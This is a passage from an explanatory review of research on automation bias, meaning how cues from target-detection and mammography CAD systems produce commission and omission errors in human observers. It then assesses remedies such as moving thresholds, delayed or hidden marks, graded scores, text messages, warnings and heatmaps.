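At 85% reliability, there are between five and six correct cues for every wrong one. If one could measure benefits and harms on the same scale, the helmet cue would be better overall if its extra benefit per correct cue was more than about 18% of its extra harm per wrong cue. This threshold is easy to meet when an error wastes a few seconds, but it may be very hard to meet when an error leads a soldier to fire at the wrong person.

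Under the decision rule from earlier, with the example detector at 50% prevalence and equally serious errors, an observer should report a cued object even when it looks somewhat unlike a target. If a false report is 100 times as bad as a miss, the observer should report the object only if it looks at least 13 times more like a target than a non-target. So an operator whose report only sends a second drone for a closer look should comply readily with the cue, but one whose report triggers a strike should not, even though the cue is equally accurate in both cases.

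### A correct cue can hide another target

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) also tested how cues affect the search for things that are not cued. They asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets while doing a second task that involved the terrain. Half of the participants steered through the terrain themselves. According to *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), the system cued only some of the targets, and its cues were right either 100% or 75% of the time.

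Yeh (2000) reports in her doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that cues helped people find targets they expected but drew attention away from targets they did not expect. Warden and colleagues add that the unmarked threats people overlooked in this line of research included high-priority ones, so a person may find a cued vehicle but miss a more dangerous object nearby.

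Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, in which attention stays on what the display indicates at the expense of the rest of the scene. The cue here could be correct, unlike the misplaced boxes on mammograms, and the unexpected target appeared together with the cued object. An observer who follows a correct cue makes no commission error, but the cue may still cause an omission error. Scoring the system only on whether its cues are correct would leave out these omissions.

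People noticed the unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable. Similarly, in the letter search by Moher and colleagues, people kept searching if the circles were usually wrong. This suggests that tunnelling depends partly on what people have learned to expect from the cues, and not just on an arrow catching the eye. More accurate cues could therefore make people miss more of the targets that the system is not designed to mark.

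Some of the harm may come from obstruction rather than trust, because images on a helmet display lie over the scene and can make small objects behind them harder to see. Aircraft head-up displays, which project information in front of the pilot's view, pose a related problem. Warden and colleagues cite a combined analysis of earlier studies in which displays that lined up with the outside world helped pilots use the displayed information but made them worse at noticing events that the display did not show. To separate tunnelling from obstruction, researchers would need to put unmarked targets both behind the symbols and well away from them.

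### From simulators to trained crews

The results from military personnel suggest that tunnelling is not limited to students. But 16 people are a small sample, and military personnel do not necessarily have long experience with a particular cueing system. The student pilots in the eye-tracking study had one practice leg before nine experimental ones. An experienced crew might know which alerts tend to be false, or respond to an alert from habit even while inspecting a target.

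Experience is more likely to help crews with false cues than with missing cues, because crews seldom learn of the targets they overlook. After years of flying past unmarked vehicles, a crew could become more confident in the system without judging its reliability any better. Debriefings that compare recordings with what was on the ground could correct this, but only where someone knows what was there.

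The simulations were also much busier than many real missions. Wickens and colleagues defend simulating frequent gauge failures by citing interviews in which experts on the US Army's Hunter and Shadow drones considered such failures plausible. The interviews support the gauge task but are little evidence of how often an operator will see a real target. A crew may watch an empty road for hours, and people overlook more targets when targets are rare. Fatigue could make this worse. Wohleber simulated surveillance with several drones, using 131 participants, partly because a leading theory of why attention fades over time had not been tested enough on such complex work.

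In real crews, one person may fly while another operates the camera, which would reduce the competition between jobs that caused so much trouble in the simulator. The camera operator would still have to divide attention between a marked object and the rest of the picture. Two people watching the same marks could also make the same error.

The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to a real system, because the researchers chose the error rates, told pilots which errors to expect and used targets that did not react. The slow response to true alerts after false ones is more likely to carry over, because the difference was large and the cry-wolf effect also appears in other kinds of work. It is less certain that crews search worse when an alarm for a separate task fails to detect problems. The experiments with soldiers give good reason to expect that cueing an object makes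 people more likely to miss unmarked threats near it, but an adversary who learns what the software fails to mark could make this effect much larger than the researchers measured.

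## Ways to reduce one cost and what they do to the other

Switching off a cueing system would remove both costs, but it would also deprive observers of correct cues. Milder remedies can have the same drawback. If cues are less persuasive, observers will follow fewer false ones but may also dismiss more correct ones. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring commission errors, omission errors and the detection of correctly marked targets. Researchers have tried most remedies only on students.

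### Moving the threshold

Lowering the system's threshold is the most direct way to reduce omission errors, because the system then leaves fewer targets unmarked. *Automation bias in action* advises taking this into account when calibrating thresholds.

The table shows results for the example detector at three thresholds, applied to 1,000 images of which ten contain a target. The detector's d' is 1.95 at every threshold, and it places at most one false mark on an image. Suppose observers find 97% of marked targets. The last two rows compare two kinds of observer. Those who rely heavily on the system find only 56% of unmarked targets, while those who search unmarked images as they would alone find 80%. All three detection rates are illustrative.

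| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets marked | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of non-targets marked | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Targets left unmarked | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| False marks | 25 | 99 | 248 |
| Share of marks that are on a target | 17% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Targets found by reliant observers | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Targets found by observers who keep searching | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

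For reliant observers, going from the middle threshold to the low one raises the number of targets found from 8.7 to 9.3 but adds about 149 false marks. If they accepted 11% of those marks, as volunteers did in one mammogram experiment, they would make about 27 more false reports for each additional target found. Only about ten of those 27 would be due to the marks, because the volunteers also reported a mass in 7% of the empty mammograms that had no box.

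If the extra false marks caused a cry-wolf effect that lowered detection of marked targets from 97% to 90%, the whole gain would disappear.

Greater reliance on the marks would do less damage with the low threshold. Only one unmarked image in about 740 then contains a target, so people have good reason to search those images less. Even if they missed every unmarked target, they would still find 8.7 of the ten. But checking the extra marks, at ten seconds each, would add about 25 minutes per 1,000 images, and a hurried observer might take some of that time from the search for everything else.

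The last row of the table shows another way to get the same gain. With the middle threshold, observers who keep searching find 9.3 targets, as many as reliant observers find with the low threshold, and they face no additional false marks. However, they spend more time on unmarked images. Most of the other remedies are meant to produce this kind of improvement by changing how people use the system without changing its accuracy.

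### Showing the cue after a first search

A box that appears only after the observer has searched the image can't distract them during that search. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Melina Kunar (2022) tested whether delaying the box helps. Twenty volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms with any box visible from the start. In another session, they searched each of 1,000 mammograms without a box and answered, then saw it again with its box, if it had one, and answered a second time. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. The box was around the cancer in 60% of these, somewhere else in 20% and missing in 20%.

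Volunteers missed 21% of cancers when the box came late and 29% when it was there from the start, and their rate of false reports did not reliably differ. The improvement came mainly from cancers with a misplaced box. For cancers with no box, any difference could have been due to chance. When the box was correct, volunteers missed more cancers with the delay (11%) than without it (6%).

Kunar suggests that confirmation bias caused these extra misses. Volunteers who had already decided a mammogram was clear may have stuck to that answer when a box contradicted it. They also reconsidered only briefly, taking about half a second to give the second answer after 1.25 seconds for the first.

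Whether late boxes reduce misses overall therefore depends on how many cancers the system marks correctly. The break-even point is between 74% and 85%, depending on how the three kinds of cue were averaged to get the overall figures of 21% and 29%. With a system that marks 90% of cancers, as some CAD software does, late boxes would add more misses among correctly marked cancers than they would prevent among the rest. A radiologist who gave each mark proper attention could avoid many of those added misses.

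Kunar thinks performance with misplaced boxes improved because volunteers trusted a late box to have caught something they had overlooked. If so, they were accepting healthy tissue as cancer and getting credit for cancers they had not found, because the experiment scored whole images. But such trust should also have led them to accept more false boxes on mammograms without a cancer, and it did not. It seems more likely that they found some of the cancers on the first search, before the box could distract them. Asking volunteers to click on the cancer, as Kunar recommends for future work, would show which explanation is right.

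Readers who know the marks are coming may also search less carefully at first, relying on the software to catch what they miss. Ethan Du-Crow and colleagues found signs of this in an eye-tracking experiment that Kunar describes, in which people covered less of an image on their first look when marks were coming than when none were. She replies that her volunteers found more cancers with late boxes than with immediate ones, but that comparison can't show that the first search was as thorough as a search without any system.

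American regulators require radiologists to view the unmarked image before they see the marks, according to Kunar. Her experiments give that rule some support, but they tested students with no medical training.

### Hiding the cue until the reader asks

In Kunar's other experiment, volunteers could ask to see the box after each search but did so on only about a third of trials. They were not reliably more likely to ask when a cancer was present. Compared with automatic boxes, optional ones nearly halved false reports but raised missed cancers from 26% to 32%. Volunteers never saw many of the correct boxes, so this remedy reduced commission errors largely by reducing use of the system.

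Trafton Drew and colleagues (2020) tested a system that shows its findings only for places the observer selects. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes their two experiments, in which students looked for a perfectly formed T among Ls and imperfect Ts. In the first, the system's marks were always visible, and the 30 students were much less likely to find a target the system had missed. The effect was larger when 10% of the images contained a target than when 50% did.

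In the second experiment, 31 other students saw the system's verdict only after they had clicked a location. The system's misses no longer affected their performance. The system gave them a small benefit when targets were rare and none when targets were common.

Drew and colleagues suggest that visible marks make people demand more evidence from anything unmarked. If the marks stay hidden until the observer clicks, the observer can't treat the rest of the image as already checked. But a hidden cue can only help someone judge an object they have found, not lead them to one they have overlooked, and it gives up the faster search that makes cues attractive. Kunar also points out that the students earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to consult the system, and that Drew and colleagues did not directly compare hidden with visible marks.

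*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) shows the loss of guidance clearly. In its experiment, 42 people (44, according to the abstract) looked for small clusters of calcium specks in artificial images resembling breast tissue. In one condition, clicking on a suspicious spot revealed a prompt if the system had one there. The system had prompts for 36 of the 40 clusters, but the median participant uncovered only 15 of those prompts. Participants found 65.7% of the clusters with the system and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

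People accepted a larger share of the false prompts they saw when they had to click to reveal them. The median participant uncovered ten of the system's 200 false prompts, and people typically marked 71% of the ones they uncovered as targets. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where prompts appeared automatically after a first search, people looked at a median of 48 false prompts and accepted only 14%. Both results come to about seven accepted false prompts per person. Click-to-reveal prompts are probably more persuasive because people uncover them only on spots they already suspect.

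Even so, the system did not increase false reports overall. Participants clicked on a median of about 108 places where it had no prompt and marked only 1.2% of them. Du-Crow and colleagues think that people took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that there was no target, which would have spared them some false reports of their own. However, anyone who clicked on one of the four clusters without a prompt would have received the same reassurance, so avoiding false reports in this way risks more omission errors.

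Radiologists seem to benefit more from interactive systems than these volunteers did. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% without a change in the recall rate. Hupse and colleagues (2013) found that readers detected masses better with interactive prompts than with automatic ones, although Kunar notes that cancer was common in their test and that readers saw some mammograms more than once. Radiologists may benefit more partly because they know which parts of a breast are worth clicking on, while the volunteers' artificial images had no anatomy to guide the search. These overall results don't show how well readers detected the cancers that the system missed.

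### Graded marks and confidence values

An ordinary mark looks the same whether the evidence is far above the software's threshold or only just over it. A graded mark uses colour, size or a number to show how strong the evidence is.

Showing the system's scores should, in theory, reduce both costs. A weak false mark would change the observer's judgement only slightly, and a target just below the threshold would still get a fairly high score. In the earlier example, an observer with a d' of 2 judges 1,000 images, half of them containing a target. This observer makes 159 errors alone and 101 with the best possible use of yes-or-no marks. If they could perfectly combine the system's exact score for every image with their own independent evidence, they would make 81.

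Du-Crow and colleagues cite an experiment by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) that compared graded marks with yes-or-no marks. Observers saw six patches of coloured dots, picked the one that looked most like a target and rated how sure they were. They separated targets from non-targets better when the colour of a ring around each patch showed the strength of the system's evidence than when a ring either appeared or didn't. In a later experiment, grading only the marks above the threshold also worked better than yes-or-no marks, so a designer may not need to show a score for every part of an image.

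The advantage was small, and it was weaker in the one experiment that included rare targets. That experiment also compared a yes-or-no system that marked 95% of targets and 20% of non-targets with one that marked 80% and 5%. Observers performed about equally well with both, but with only 12 observers, a moderate effect of the threshold could have gone undetected. Cunningham and colleagues mainly measured the area under the curve, which does not separate commission from omission errors. Observers missed more targets when targets were rare, with either kind of mark.

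Confidence values can also mislead. In the experiments by Du-Crow and colleagues, each prompt came with a value from 1 to 100, and people were more likely to accept a prompt with a high value whether it was true or false. The values were no guide to which prompts were true, because the researchers had given the false prompts random values from the same distribution as the true ones. For true prompts, the value reflected how many people had found that cluster unaided in an earlier experiment. The clusters that were hardest to find therefore had the lowest values, and people were most likely to dismiss the prompts for them.

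Scores from a real system should better indicate whether a mark is correct. But if the same cancers are difficult for both the software and radiologists, the software will give low scores to many of the cancers radiologists need help with.

In the second experiment, 43 people used the same prompts with and without a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. An image with a score of 10 had an 82% chance of containing a cluster. The score made people search high-scoring images for longer, but the share of clusters they found in images that scored 10 rose by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Their false reports rose by more than a third on images with scores above 7 and fell by at least 13% on images that scored 1, 2 or 4. So the score changed how willing people were to report something, without clearly helping them find the clusters.

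*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examines professional readers' recall decisions on 315 cancer cases and 861 normal cases from two screening centres. Readers were more likely to recall cancerous masses with larger prompts, but prompt size made no difference for calcifications. They also recalled normal cases more often when the prompts were larger. The larger prompts may have fallen on more suspicious tissue, so the study doesn't prove that size itself caused the extra recalls. The results fit the laboratory finding that a stronger signal makes people more likely to accept a mark, whether or not the mark is right.

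### A message instead of a mark

If boxes cause errors mainly by attracting attention, a message beside the image should cause fewer errors. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested such messages in *The message matters*. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 students searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The system flagged 20 of the 30 mammograms with cancer and 90 of the 270 without.

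The flag was the message "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. In one experiment of each pair, the remaining images had no message. In the other, they were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", respectively.

Across the four experiments, the messages still led students to miss more cancers when the system had not flagged them, and to make more false reports when it had flagged an image without cancer. Attention-grabbing boxes therefore can't fully explain either cost.

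Students missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only flagged images did. The added messages saying that there was no cancer gave them no new information, because 95% of the unflagged images were clear with or without the messages. The added messages did not reduce false reports either. Different students took part in each experiment, but if the result holds, designers could avoid some omission errors by not telling the reader that an image is clear.

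Softer wording was less useful. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was smaller with "likely" than with "present", at least partly because correct messages were no longer helping. In one of the "likely" experiments, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Their d' was also lower with "likely" than with "present". A remedy therefore needs to be judged on correct cues as well as on errors.

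Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the system displayed "Cancer Present" and otherwise showed nothing. Patterson and Kunar recommend trying that version in clinics. They did not test it on medical readers or compare any version with unaided search. A message gives no location, so it can't shorten a search the way a box can.

### Warning the reader

A warning costs almost nothing and requires no change to the software. In their experiments on framing, Kunar and Watson told 20 volunteers that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. They told another 20 that the boxes were accurate and asked them to use the boxes.

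When half of the mammograms contained a cancer, the warned volunteers made fewer false reports on images with a false box and missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. The warning did not make them worse at finding correctly marked cancers, but it also did not help them find cancers without a box. When only a tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer, the warning still reduced false reports but did not reliably reduce misses of any kind.

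This warning was therefore better at reducing commission errors than omission errors, especially when targets were rare. One likely reason is that it did not make people search for longer, since someone can distrust a box without searching the rest of the image more thoroughly. In the experiment with common cancers, warned volunteers averaged 1.6 seconds per mammogram and encouraged ones averaged 1.7.

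The comparison may exaggerate the effect of a warning, because there was no group with neutral instructions and some of the difference could come from the encouragement the other group received. The warned volunteers also kept the benefit of correct boxes only because they failed to ignore the boxes, so a radiologist who obeyed such a warning would lose that benefit. A more specific warning, such as one stating the share of cancers the software leaves unmarked, might give radiologists a reason to keep searching without making them distrust its marks.

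*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* is a pilot study of briefings for medical readers. Before reading 15 mammograms, different groups watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, and a control group watched no video. Each reader can see only a few AI errors of either kind in 15 mammograms, so it would take a larger study to show whether a briefing reduces one cost without increasing the other.

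### Explaining the advice

Some systems try to explain their output with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced it. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help radiologists reject bad advice. Six breast radiologists in Milan each read 200 mammograms under three conditions, at least a month apart. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they read first without AI, then with a category suggested by the AI, then with both the category and a heatmap.

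The researchers secretly changed 30% of the suggestions by one category. The radiologists saw half of the altered suggestions before deciding and half after. The table shows how often these suggestions misled them.

| | Advice before the decision | Advice after a first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| Category and heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

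Heatmaps were associated with about half as many errors of this kind. The effect may be smaller than the raw figures suggest. In a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, the odds ratio for advice given before the decision was 0.56, which corresponds to a fall in the error rate from 36% to about 24%, a reduction of a third.

On mammograms where the AI's suggestions were unaltered, the radiologists were still more accurate with the AI and heatmaps (90.1%) than when they read alone (86.2%).

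Deciding first gave these professionals little protection. The column for later advice counts only cases in which a radiologist abandoned a correct first decision for the AI's wrong one. Radiologists who were wrong at first could not be counted as misled, so the rate among those who were right at first may have been higher than 33.9%. Students in Kunar's experiment gained more from searching first, but mostly because they avoided a distracting box, whereas a suggested category doesn't point to a location.

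The study has several weaknesses as a test of heatmaps. If every radiologist went through the conditions in the order given, the heatmaps always came last, after two earlier readings of the same mammograms. Familiarity with the cases, or with the AI's mistakes, could then explain some of the improvement. The study also had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and half of the mammograms showed a malignancy.

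The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch because of how the researchers created them. They changed the AI's suggested category, and if they left the heatmap unchanged, it would have matched the original advice rather than the false advice. When a real system makes an error, the same faulty analysis produces both its advice and its heatmap, so a bright patch over healthy tissue might make a false alarm more convincing.

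The published rates also combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low, so they don't show which of the two costs the heatmaps reduced. Heatmaps may help less with omission errors, because a heatmap can show a radiologist that the software ignored part of the breast, but she still has to search that part herself to find a cancer there.
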